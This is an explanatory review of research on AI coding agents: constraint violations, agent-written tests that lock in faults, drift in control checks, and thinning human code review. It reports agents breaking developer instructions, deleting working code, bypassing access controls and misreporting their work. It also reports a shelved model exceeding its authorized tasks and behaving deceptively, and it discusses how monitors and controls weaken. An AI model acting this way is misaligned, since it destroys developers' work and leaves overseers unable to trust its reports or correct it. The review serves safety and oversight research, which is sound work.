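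The consequences were mostly small. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer only wasted effort or lost trust in the agent, and the agent did damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes. However, GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time. How the episode ended was visible in the logs in only 1,504 cases. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself without prompting. Tang and colleagues warn against treating the low rate of damage as a sign that agents are safe, since developers were catching problems before they spread.

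Code editor sessions, where developers tend to work closely with the agent, had 0.132 episodes per developer message, compared with 0.051 in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate broader tasks. But constraint violations made up 49% of command-line episodes, compared with 32% in editors, and any damage from command-line episodes was more likely to reach beyond the code, such as to deployments. The two groups also used different agents for different work, so the setting itself may not have caused these differences.

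Public bug reports suggest a much more serious problem. Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues that users had filed on GitHub for 13 AI models and coding tools. They narrowed these to 789 by having three language models vote on which issues described safety failures. Human annotators read those and confirmed 547. On trial sets of 30 and 39 issues, the annotators agreed almost perfectly with the lead researcher. But they did not see any real failures that the models had filtered out.

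In 221 of the 547 failures, the agent broke a constraint or instruction. It carried out a destructive operation in 134 and bypassed access controls in 100, and some failures fell into more than one category. In 89, the agent lost track of the state of the work or of constraints from earlier in the session. The researchers rated 326 failures, or 60%, as high or critical severity. One agent destroyed 23 days of work by deleting 3,421 lines of working code.

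The contrast with Tang's 11 cases of lasting damage comes largely from how each study found its cases. Developers object to small annoyances during a session, but they are more likely to file a public report when something goes badly wrong. Neither study measures how often agents fail in general. Dividing 547 by 16,586 gives the confirmed share of filed issues, which leaves out the many sessions that led to no report. In both studies, though, broken constraints are the most common complaint.

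### Changes over weeks and months

The simulated trading covers 30 quarters, or seven and a half years, but the agent works through them in a single session, using the same model throughout and with no other agents altering the portfolio. The 12 coding tasks are similarly brief. In experiments like these, researchers can isolate a cause by changing one condition at a time, but they cannot measure how quickly drift builds up in a company where models, code and instructions all keep changing.

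In Tang and colleagues' data, the rate of episodes fell between February 2025 and April 2026 by about eight per 1,000 developer messages each month. Better agents are one explanation. The growing share of command-line sessions, which had fewer episodes per message, may also have contributed. Developers may also have read the agents' work less closely and so found less to object to. The rate of complaints could therefore fall while agents slowly drifted without anyone noticing.

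Broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports also made up a growing share of complaints, while faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking one. The rise in the share of broken constraints held separately for editor and command-line sessions. The share of inaccurate self-reports rose in both settings, but neither increase was statistically significant. These shifts suggest that agents improved faster at writing code than at staying within limits. Because total complaints fell, a growing share does not mean that agents broke more constraints per message. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and finished tasks more readily than obedience to a developer's constraints or honest reporting, because obedience and honesty are harder to measure.

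Problems also tended to persist from one session to the next. After a session with an episode, the next session in the same repository had a 51.9% chance of containing one, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Agents might be picking up problems from earlier work, as the trading agents did, but a difficult project or a developer who complains readily would produce the same pattern. Repetition was strongest for malformed commands, which suggests that some of the persistence comes from unfixed problems such as a wrong file path. Comparing neighbouring sessions also cannot show whether the gap between instructions and behaviour grew over a longer period.

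User reports can capture a failure long after it happened, but only if something eventually exposes it. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small dataset. Without warning the developer, the agent chose a database that cost $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a system that should have cost about $30. The agent made the mistake at the start, so this is a case of late discovery rather than gradual change.

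Comparing successive models before release can catch changes between versions. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests the model tended to exceed its authorized tasks without checking back for instructions. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

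The same model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while also letting it push through obstacles. Astra's two main failings, exceeding its authority and misreporting its work, resemble the complaints whose share was growing in Tang's data, and the trade-off Jain describes fits the researchers' suspicion about training. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Tang's data covers public sessions with many agents and Astra is a single unreleased model.

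The press accounts do not give failure rates, so the size of the change between models is unclear. Pre-release tests cannot show how a model would behave after months of work on a codebase it had helped write. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression and keep refining the model, but it gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

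## How checks weaken as an agent's own code becomes the standard

After months of work on one codebase, a coding agent meets the output of earlier sessions whenever it starts a task. It reads existing code to learn how the project does things, runs the tests to find out whether a change works, and consults the documents to learn what the software should do. People who review the change use the same material to judge what looks normal. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, call this process codebase saturation and warn that it could build an agent's biases into the tests that ought to expose them. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

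1. A check compares new work with a reference.
2. Tests, documents and past code supply much of that reference.
3. Agents write a growing share of those tests, documents and code.
4. An agent's errors are systematic, meaning that it tends to make the same mistake in the same kind of situation.
5. The reference therefore comes to contain the agent's errors and stops exposing them.

Suppose an agent tends to assume that every customer is in the server's time zone. It writes code that stamps exported files with the server's date, and a test that checks for that date. The test passes. A later agent reads both and dates invoices the same way, and a reviewer who compares the invoice code with the export code finds them consistent. Nobody notices the error until a customer in Auckland receives an invoice with yesterday's date.

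### Where the reference comes from

A check can compare work with a reference outside the codebase. A program that crashes has failed, even if it passes its tests. The customer in Auckland compares the invoice with a calendar. Checks like these can catch errors that a saturated codebase would hide, but they often come late. The developer whose agent chose an oversized database learned about it from the bill six months later.

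Written requirements can also serve as a reference outside the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tested whether language models can work out a test's expected result from a requirement alone. The researchers took ten real bugs from a Java benchmark, compared the code before and after each fix, and described each change by hand as a business requirement. Five models then wrote checks without seeing the code. The checks agreed more closely with the requirements than with the software's actual behaviour, so a model doesn't have to copy existing behaviour when it has a requirement to work from. However, the people who wrote the requirements had already seen the fixes and knew which details to mention, which made the task easier.

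Writing tests from requirements can also expose what the requirements leave out. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, gave a model the specification of a small service and asked it to write tests before it saw the code. In 91% of runs, the model reported at least one question the specification left open, such as whether a rule to ignore capitalization applied beyond the basic Latin alphabet.

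Each of those specifications contained ten requirements. A request such as "The export button isn't working, please fix it" doesn't mention time zones, and an agent given only that request will look in the codebase for the remaining requirements. On teams that write little down, such as those that work from prototypes, the codebase therefore supplies most of the standard for checking the agent's work.

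### Who writes the tests

Agents' share of the tests in open-source projects is much smaller than their share of new code at Anthropic or Google. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* attributed 7% of test commits to agents, and 17% in repositories created in 2025. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) put agents' typical share of test additions in broader open-source development at 10–15%, but in one of the ten TypeScript projects it examined, AI had written all the added tests. These figures are from early 2026 or earlier, and agents' share has probably grown since.

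*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that an OpenAI team built over five months without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote the application, the tests, the documentation and the settings for the automatic checks. Codex also repeated patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones. At first the team spent Fridays cleaning these up. Later it recorded principles in the repository and had agents regularly search for code that departed from them. The principles gave the agents a reference other than their own past code, but agents still did the checking.

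Most codebases start with tests that people wrote, and it matters how fast those tests disappear. Suppose a suite starts with 1,000 human-written tests, and an agent rewrites a random 8% of the suite each month. About 92% of the remaining human-written tests survive each month, so the human share after n months is about 0.92ⁿ. After 12 months, about 368 human-written tests (37%) remain, and after 24 months, about 135 (14%).

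Now suppose that five of the original tests use customers outside the server's time zone, and that the agent drops this detail whenever it rewrites one of them. The chance that none of the five survives is:

(1 − 0.92ⁿ)⁵

This comes to about 10% after one year and 48% after two. The suite would still contain 1,000 tests, and all of them could pass every day.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Tests of one feature often sit in the same file, which an agent may rewrite all at once. If the five tests always disappear together, the chance of losing them is 63% after one year and 86% after two. But an agent can also rewrite a test and keep what it checks. If the tests were rewritten separately and the agent kept the time-zone detail in half of its rewrites, the chance of losing that detail from all five would be below 1% after one year and about 10% after two.

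In real projects, agents seem to dilute a test suite with new tests more than they replace existing ones. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed traces of an agent with 95,759 that did not, across 391 Java repositories. For changes of the same size in the same repository, the odds that a pull request added tests were 50–58% higher if an agent had taken part. The odds of modifying tests were 24–30% lower, and the odds of deleting them were 23–49% lower. These ratios don't give the monthly rate at which agents rewrite tests, so they can't rule out 8%.

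If the agent in the example instead diluted the human tests, by adding 80 tests a month and leaving the old ones alone, the human share would fall to 51% after a year. All five time-zone tests would survive, so old features would stay protected. The risk would be in new features, such as the invoices, where agents may have written every test.

An old test can also stay in place after it stops being useful. In one case, three coding agents left a stale test alone after a code change. Milanese and colleagues cite benchmark results in which agents do worst on stale tests that still pass, because there is no failure to respond to.

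### Whether an agent repeats its errors

A systematic error is harder to catch than a random one because a second session is likely to make it too. If agents made their mistakes at random, the second session would often write a test with the right date, and the test would fail.

Sion and April looked for the worst case, in which an agent misreads a specification and then writes code and tests that agree with each other but are both wrong. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services five times each: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. All 15 programs passed held-out tests, which the agent could neither see nor edit, so there was no misreading for the agent's code and tests to share.

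The agent's own tests had gaps, however. The researchers planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services, one at a time, and ran the tests on each faulty version. The tests the agent wrote while building the services caught 85% of the faults on average. Tests written by the same model in a fresh session, which first worked from the specification alone and later saw the code, caught 95%.

In the payments service, for example, the agent correctly tied the key that prevents a double charge to the user rather than to a login session, but it never tested this. If a later change had tied the key to the session, the agent's tests would still have passed. The agent's tests missed this fault and a similar one in all five runs, while the fresh session caught them in 6 out of 10 attempts.

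This supports only part of the argument. The agent didn't build mistakes into its tests, but some of its omissions were systematic. A missing check does no harm while the code is right, but if a later agent breaks that code, the tests won't catch it. The evidence is also narrow. The fresh session did better on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. Sion and April acknowledge that precise specifications and a strong model may have prevented the misreadings they were looking for.

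Replacing the model may not break the cycle. A new model has different habits, but it starts from tests that the old one wrote, and when those tests pass, it has little reason to check whether their expected results are correct. Different models also make some of the same errors.

### Tests that protect a fault

An error can enter the reference even if the agent that writes the test would never have made that error. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) studied this in three established Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. The study took 145 merged pull requests and planted small faults in the code around each change, such as an altered constant or comparison. It kept only the faults that the library's own tests missed.

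For each fault, the researchers showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, and asked for a test of the changed lines. The model never saw the correct version. It had up to six turns to revise its test until the test passed and covered those lines. The researchers then ran the test on both the faulty and the correct code:

| On faulty code | On correct code | What the test does | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
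|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Protects the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Passes | Cannot tell the versions apart | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | Rejects both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call to the function produced an error. The model wrote a test that expected the error. Anyone who later repairs the function will see this test fail and have to work out whether the repair or the test is wrong. An agent told to make the tests pass might put the fault back.

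The researchers included a fault only if a language model, given both the correct and faulty functions, could write a test that distinguished them. When the model had only the faulty version as its reference, it was several times more likely to write a test that protected the fault than one that revealed it.

A developer's slip or an agent's one-off mistake can also enter the reference if the next test treats current behaviour as correct, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on systematic errors. The problem isn't specific to language models either, because older test generators also record whatever the code does. Charoosaei and colleagues cite a related study in which tests generated from faulty code caught about 14% of faults, down from 25%.

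To find out how long the effect lasts, the researchers replayed each library's later history, covering up to 49 further pull requests and as long as 14 months. By the end, 83–91% of the tests that protected a fault still did so. In almost all the other cases, developers had rewritten the faulty code for unrelated reasons. Only seven of the 2,480 tests came to detect their fault. Some persistence is to be expected, because a test usually gives the same result if nobody edits it or fixes the code. More tellingly, the libraries' own tests eventually caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. The replay could not show how many faults users would have reported.

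Faults also accumulated when the researchers combined them in one codebase, which they call a deliberately adverse stress test. With up to 24 faults present at once, the generated tests still protected 83–92% of them at the end.

The 8–17% in the table applies only to tests written for code that already contains a fault, so it is not the share of all AI-written tests that are wrong. The faults were artificial, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model. The method also favoured tests that protect faults, because the model kept revising each test until it passed on the faulty code. Existing tools usually also require a test to pass, and discard it if it fails. A developer would investigate such a failure, and the tools could likewise report it as a possible fault in the code.

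The existing tests also missed many planted faults. Of those the researchers could test, they caught 59% in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and only 16% in pandas. These figures may understate how good the suites are, because the researchers chose pull requests that the existing tests did not fully cover. Still, they show how an agent could improve a weak suite overall while adding some tests that protect faults.

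### A safety analysis of a generic AI developer

Tests are only one of the checks on an agent. In the Oxford and SaferAI study that Help Net Security summarised, Carlucci and colleagues examined how the checks work together. They had no access to a developer's internal operations, so they reconstructed a generic AI company from public sources, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's risk reports, OpenAI's description of its monitoring, and Californian and European law.

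They were interested in loss of control, which they define as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes made by AI in time to prevent serious harm. They assumed the company already had substantial safeguards, including monitoring, sandboxes for at least some agents, and human review before code merges. The assumption about review may be too optimistic, since people on the Claude Code team no longer review everything.

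The researchers used three methods designed for complex systems, where an accident can happen even though no single part has failed. One of them, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is used to find gaps in a plan. For each action that keeps the system safe, the analyst asks who takes it, what it acts on, and how that person learns whether it worked. The researchers treated the published documents as the plan and noted what was missing from them.

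Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks at how those actions could go wrong. Someone might fail to act, act when they shouldn't, or act too early or too late. For example, a safety team might correctly decide to shut down an agent and have a working shutdown command, but approval takes so long that the agent does the damage first.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is used to study what happens when everything works as designed but ordinary variations coincide. A vague request, a hurried review and a late alert may each be tolerable alone, but together they can let a harmful change through. The researchers modelled six activities: a developer assigns and submits work, an agent writes it, reviewers and automatic checks decide whether to merge it, a monitor reads the session, one team provides computing infrastructure, and another sets policies.

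The merge decision draws on the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules, and the monitor's risk score. Since that score may arrive after the merge, the decision may rest on only the other three. The researchers used this model to derive four patterns in which sound checks could weaken.

### Four ways for sound checks to weaken

In the model, codebase saturation comes from a loop. An agent writes code and an explanation, a developer submits them, reviewers accept them into the codebase, and the agent reads the codebase when it starts its next task. Over months, this affects the tests, the documents, and the reviewers' sense of what is normal. Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment supports one link in the loop, from faulty code to the tests that protect it. There is no comparable measurement of how agent-written documents change what reviewers accept.

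Control drift can build up through routine decisions. People leave permission exceptions in place, remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and keep the same review requirements while the number of pull requests grows, so each one gets less attention. Each decision can be reasonable, but Carlucci and colleagues point out that they all respond to the same pressures (the desire to work faster, tiredness with false alarms, and growing trust in the agent) and so push in the same direction. Their model also has a single policy-making function that sets the rules for the developer, the agent, the merge process and the monitor, so drift in that function can weaken all four at once.

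Suppose three checks each miss 10% of harmful changes and their misses are unrelated. Then 1 in 1,000 harmful changes gets past all three. If each check loosens until it misses 30%, 27 in 1,000 get through. The people responsible for any one check would see its misses triple at most, while the number of harmful changes getting past all three would rise 27-fold. If the checks also tended to miss the same changes, even more would get through.

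Switching to a new model can weaken checks immediately. The company may have tuned its monitor, system prompt and review rules to the old model's mistakes, while the new model makes different ones or can do things the old one could not. Carlucci and colleagues warn that this could happen when staff get a new model before the company has finished testing it or built suitable monitors. An auditor may be able to find control drift by looking for small policy changes, but a new model can weaken checks even if no one changes a rule.

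In the last pattern, a reviewer who first reads the agent's explanation of its code may check only whether the code does what the agent described, and not what else it does. In the export example, a reviewer could confirm that the agent had raised the time limit, as described, without noticing that the limit applies to every request. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this anchoring affects even careful reviewers with plenty of time. The claim is plausible, but they did not test it on reviewers, and they acknowledge that only operational data could show how strong the effect is.

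The same caution applies to all four patterns. Public documents describe how a company intends to work, whereas FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. The researchers call the patterns candidates and do not rank them by likelihood or severity, because they lack the data. Other analysts might have drawn the model differently. A language model helped suggest candidate patterns, and the researchers say this could have skewed the selection even though they reviewed its output. They rejected some candidates, including one in which an agent leaks information through the side effects of its work. They judged that one unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed.

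FRAM also assumes everyone and everything in the system is doing its best under imperfect conditions. None of the four patterns requires an agent that deliberately avoids its checks. If an agent did adapt its behaviour to avoid those checks, the analysis could underestimate the danger, because the agent could seek out weaknesses that would otherwise matter only by chance.

### Policies without a named owner

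Someone has to notice when rules loosen, and the published documents often don't identify who. Using STECA, Carlucci and colleagues found four actions that the public record describes without naming who takes them:

- maintaining the policy on what models can access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
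- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

A company may have assigned these jobs internally without publishing the names. But California's SB 53 requires the risk assessments, quarterly summaries and incident reports, so outsiders can reasonably expect a named owner for those.

The safeguards that restrict agents have a similar gap. The documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, sandboxes, and automatic tests of security-relevant properties, but not who writes and updates the policy behind each one. A sandbox can work perfectly and still be too permissive if its settings have accumulated exceptions. Code review may not reveal this, just as it missed the combined effect of the forty small changes to guest accounts. A named owner could compare the full set of permissions with the set the company originally approved.

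Carlucci and colleagues also found that the documents name an executive who can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to withdraw it. This imbalance may be smaller than it seems, because the researchers' list of controls lets the same executive restrict deployment as part of decisions about scaling. The documents are less clear about who can act if confidence in a model falls once it is in use.

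### What auditors could measure

A company could answer the questions about ownership by publishing a more detailed description of its controls. Such a description would not reveal control drift, because the same rule can remain on paper while people apply it less and less strictly. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose that developers report operational figures at regular intervals:

- the share of agent activity that monitors cover
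- the time between an alert and an intervention
- the number of agent-written pull requests relative to reviewers' capacity
- the quality of reviews, judged from a sample
- the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules

No single figure would be enough to show whether checks have weakened. If a monitor's alerts fall by half in six months, the agents may have improved, or someone may have raised the alert threshold. An auditor would need the threshold's history to tell which. If reviewers handle twice as many pull requests and reject fewer of them, the code may be better or the reviews may be worse. A second, slower review of a random sample would help to distinguish the two.

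Some of these figures could help an attacker, or an agent, find gaps in monitoring, so the researchers recommend two tiers of disclosure. The public would see totals or redacted figures in safety reports, while an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contracted company, would receive the full data in confidence. They note that current regulation generally does not require this kind of reporting. The auditor would also have to check the systems that produce the figures, since agents may have written some of the logging code.

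Sion and April's experiment shows how such code can mislead. The program that ran their tests couldn't handle one common type of test and reported each one as a failure. This fault accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers first counted as invalid. They discovered it only after the agent objected that the failures had nothing to do with its code.

None of the proposed figures measures codebase saturation directly. A company could report the share of tests that people wrote, but that share falls whether agents add tests or replace them. It would be more informative to report how many human-written tests agents have deleted or rewritten, and how many features have only agent-written tests. A company could estimate both numbers from its version history if it reliably records which changes agents made.

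## What human reviewers can still catch

When agents have written every test for a feature, a human reviewer of the next change may be the last check that doesn't depend on the agents' own work. The reviewer sees the description and the changed lines, may open related files or run the program, and then approves the change, asks for corrections or leaves comments. A reviewer can attempt three tasks, each of which needs different information.

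Reviewers can often find bugs with little more than the code. They can see that a loop skips the last row of a file without knowing why anyone wanted the loop. But even before coding agents, finding bugs was a small part of what reviews achieved. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which only 15% of the changes from reviews affected how the code functioned, while most improved its structure or documentation.

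Reviewers also need the original request to check that a change does what somebody asked. In the export example, a reviewer can see that a new time limit for the whole server goes too far only if they know the engineer asked about one button.

Many small changes can together alter a system in a way nobody chose. To notice this, a reviewer has to compare the system at two dates, but a pull request shows only the latest change. In the guest-account example, three of the forty changes combined to let guests export files. If a team of ten assigns reviews at random, the chance that the same person reviews all three is 1 in 100. That person would also have to remember the first change when reading the last.

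Cumulative change is the hardest of these problems to catch, because every step can be free of bugs and match its own request. It also matters most for drift, which can build up without any obvious sign. A bug often causes a failure that somebody investigates, and a careful reader can question unrequested lines in a pull request, but a gradual shift may produce neither a failure nor unrequested lines.

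### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

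| Measure | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

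Output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The researchers' main estimate is that adopting and using the AI tools multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, so AI may not explain the whole increase. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Combined with the shares in the table, these figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests received no human review. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

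He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers who submitted AI-labelled changes opened more bug fixes in the following two weeks, but they also opened more of everything else, and the difference between the two increases was negligible.

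Developers usually revert a change when somebody notices that it did harm and undoing it is easier than repairing it. A steady revert rate is therefore good evidence against a sudden increase in obvious breakage, which is how He and colleagues interpret it. It is much weaker evidence that review still catches what it should, because the rate excludes faults that nobody has found and faults that developers repaired with a new change. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones.

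The revert rate provides almost no evidence about gradual drift. In the export example, no single pull request gave guests permission to export files, so there is nothing obvious to revert. Someone would revert the longer time limit only if it caused trouble and they traced the trouble to it.

### How closely people read AI-written code

In open-source projects, the difference in how often agents' and people's pull requests are reviewed is smaller than the headline figures suggest. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of agents' pull requests on GitHub received no review. But in repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, the share was 29% for agents and 35% for people. Counting only reviews that involved a person, the two groups were almost equal, at about 30% and 31%.

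About a quarter of people's review comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), only about a quarter of agents' pull requests in an average project involved anyone besides the author.

Time spent in review is a poor guide to how carefully reviewers read the code. *3100 Opinions* found that agents' pull requests moved through review faster than people's, with less discussion per line. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-authored changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than the same author's other changes of similar size that month. The settings differ, and both measures include time when nobody is reading the change.

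In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, to see whether individual reviewers become less careful. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

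Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust does, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and all four main agents received updates during the study. The researchers did not measure code quality directly.

Khojah and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the code the same. They asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool and shown with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for a complex 25-line passage. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which indicates how finely someone reads, did not change. Many nevertheless said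 they had read the labelled code more thoroughly.

That gap is a reason to be cautious about surveys such as *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). Most of its 239 practitioners reported trusting AI-authored pull requests less at first, but described checking them in largely similar ways. Khojah and colleagues did not measure whether participants found the faults planted in the files, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

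In the interviews, only 14 of the 32 participants reported using the prompt, even though it appeared directly above the labelled code. Seven of them treated it as a requirement to check the code against, and the others used it to help them understand the code. Nobody had told participants to check the code against the prompt, so a team that made this an explicit step might do better.

A reviewer can also catch a problem and still fail to stop it. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, describes an engineer who approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. The platform recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes merged without the fix. The engineer said that re-approving unchanged code added little and that the useful reviews "tested the claim against real domain data". An engineer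 who knows what a normal month of payments looks like can recognise a wrong total even if the code passes its tests.

### Whether people understand the code

Knowing the domain helps less if nobody knows how the code works. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either an AI agent that edited their code directly or an AI chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students with the chatbot had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about which elements their code contained, what parts of it were for and what would happen if it changed.

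The agent's users built the first version faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a difference researchers conventionally call large. When both groups then had to add features without the agent, its users did not do much better, even though they had started with more accurate code. They had been able to inspect each edit and read the agent's summaries. Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, though this may be because less engaged students were more likely to accept edits that way.

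These students had directed the agent themselves, so they were closer to a pull request's author than to a separate reviewer. The experiment still matters for review because reviewers traditionally ask the author when they have a question. If the author doesn't know why the agent changed the server's time limit, the reviewer has to work it out from the code or ask an AI model.

AI help with existing code hasn't reliably improved understanding either. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), participants who used GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar codebase finished a task in about half the time but understood the codebase no better. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read short Java programs with and without a chatbot. To measure mental effort, the researchers timed the students' responses to a small vibrating motor. Responses were 11.2% slower with the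 chatbot, suggesting greater effort, although the students did not report working harder. The researchers found no evidence of better comprehension, but most comprehension scores were close to the maximum, so the test could have missed a benefit on harder code. Some students skimmed the code or read the chatbot's explanation instead.

The way programmers get help seems to affect how well they understand generated code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) cites an experiment in which programmers answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly when short explanations appeared beside newly generated code, compared with 65.0% when they used a chatbot in the editor. Explanations tied to particular lines may keep readers looking at the code, which is easier to skip when the summary is separate.

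### Whether an explanation steers the reviewer

Carlucci and colleagues worried that reviewers who start with an agent's explanation check only what it mentions. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested something similar with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The researchers planted problems in small programs and collected 72 reviews. Reviewers started with no help, a review by ChatGPT, or a review that listed every planted problem.

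Reviewers who worked alone commented on widely varying parts of the code, while those who started with a review mostly focused on the places mentioned in it. They kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT raised. Its review helped them report more minor problems but did not increase the number of serious ones. Even the complete list of problems saved no time, because reviewers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

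This supports the claim that a text can direct a reviewer's attention. But reviewers with ChatGPT's review did about as well on serious problems as those without it, so it does not show that the text makes reviewers miss more. An agent's description of its own change could have a worse effect, because it presents the work as sound instead of inviting suspicion as a list of faults does.

Other information can influence reviewers' judgement. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) reports an earlier experiment in which an invented comprehensibility score, displayed next to the code, strongly shifted how easy developers said the code was to understand. This result concerned their ratings, not the faults they found. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants were more likely to reject a pull request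 when it was attributed to a woman or an automated program than when the same request was attributed to a man. An AI label might therefore make some reviewers stricter, whatever the description says.

Reviewers can also notice when a description is wrong. Duma and colleagues cite a study of agents' pull requests, which found that those with descriptions that did not match the code were less likely to be accepted and took longer to merge. Problems are harder to notice when the description is accurate but incomplete, as in the export example. To test this directly, researchers could give reviewers the same change, either with a description that omits a side effect or with no description, and count how many notice the side effect. The worry that descriptions anchor reviewers is plausible and partly supported, and reviewers can guard against anchoring with little effort by reading the request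 and the changed lines before the agent's description.

### Minutes per change

A reviewer with five hours a week for reviews can spend 30 minutes on each of ten changes. If the number of changes rises to eighty, each gets less than four minutes. Anthropic reports the same eightfold growth in code merged per engineer, although it measures the amount of code, not the number of changes.

A smaller rise in the number of changes also sharply reduces the review time per line if the changes get longer. At the company He and colleagues studied, the load per reviewer doubled and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. If every change were the median length, a reviewer with five hours would have 51 seconds per line for ten changes before the rise and 15 seconds per line for twenty after it. Khojah and colleagues allowed up to ten minutes per file, and their files averaged 77 lines. At ten minutes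 each, eighty changes would take more than 13 hours.

Extra AI output meant to save reviewers time can itself take time to review. In a randomised trial in late 2024, *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) found that reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at a change when they were shown AI-written fixes for their own comments, because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. Collapsing the fixes by default removed the effect.

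The main reply to this arithmetic is that reviewers never fully understood large systems. Duma and colleagues note that reviews of human-written code were already brief, with few reviewers and quick approvals. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a study at WirelessCar Sweden, reviewers lacked context and often had to switch between tasks. In He's study, most of the company's pull requests received no written comment from a human reviewer even before the company set its goal. Using thirty careful minutes per change as the baseline may therefore exaggerate what companies have lost.

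The reply is right about reviewers, but it leaves out the person who wrote the code. When code was written by hand, at least one person had worked through it line by line. Reviewers could be superficial partly because they could rely on that person's understanding of the code. The students in Balepur's experiment often lacked that understanding.

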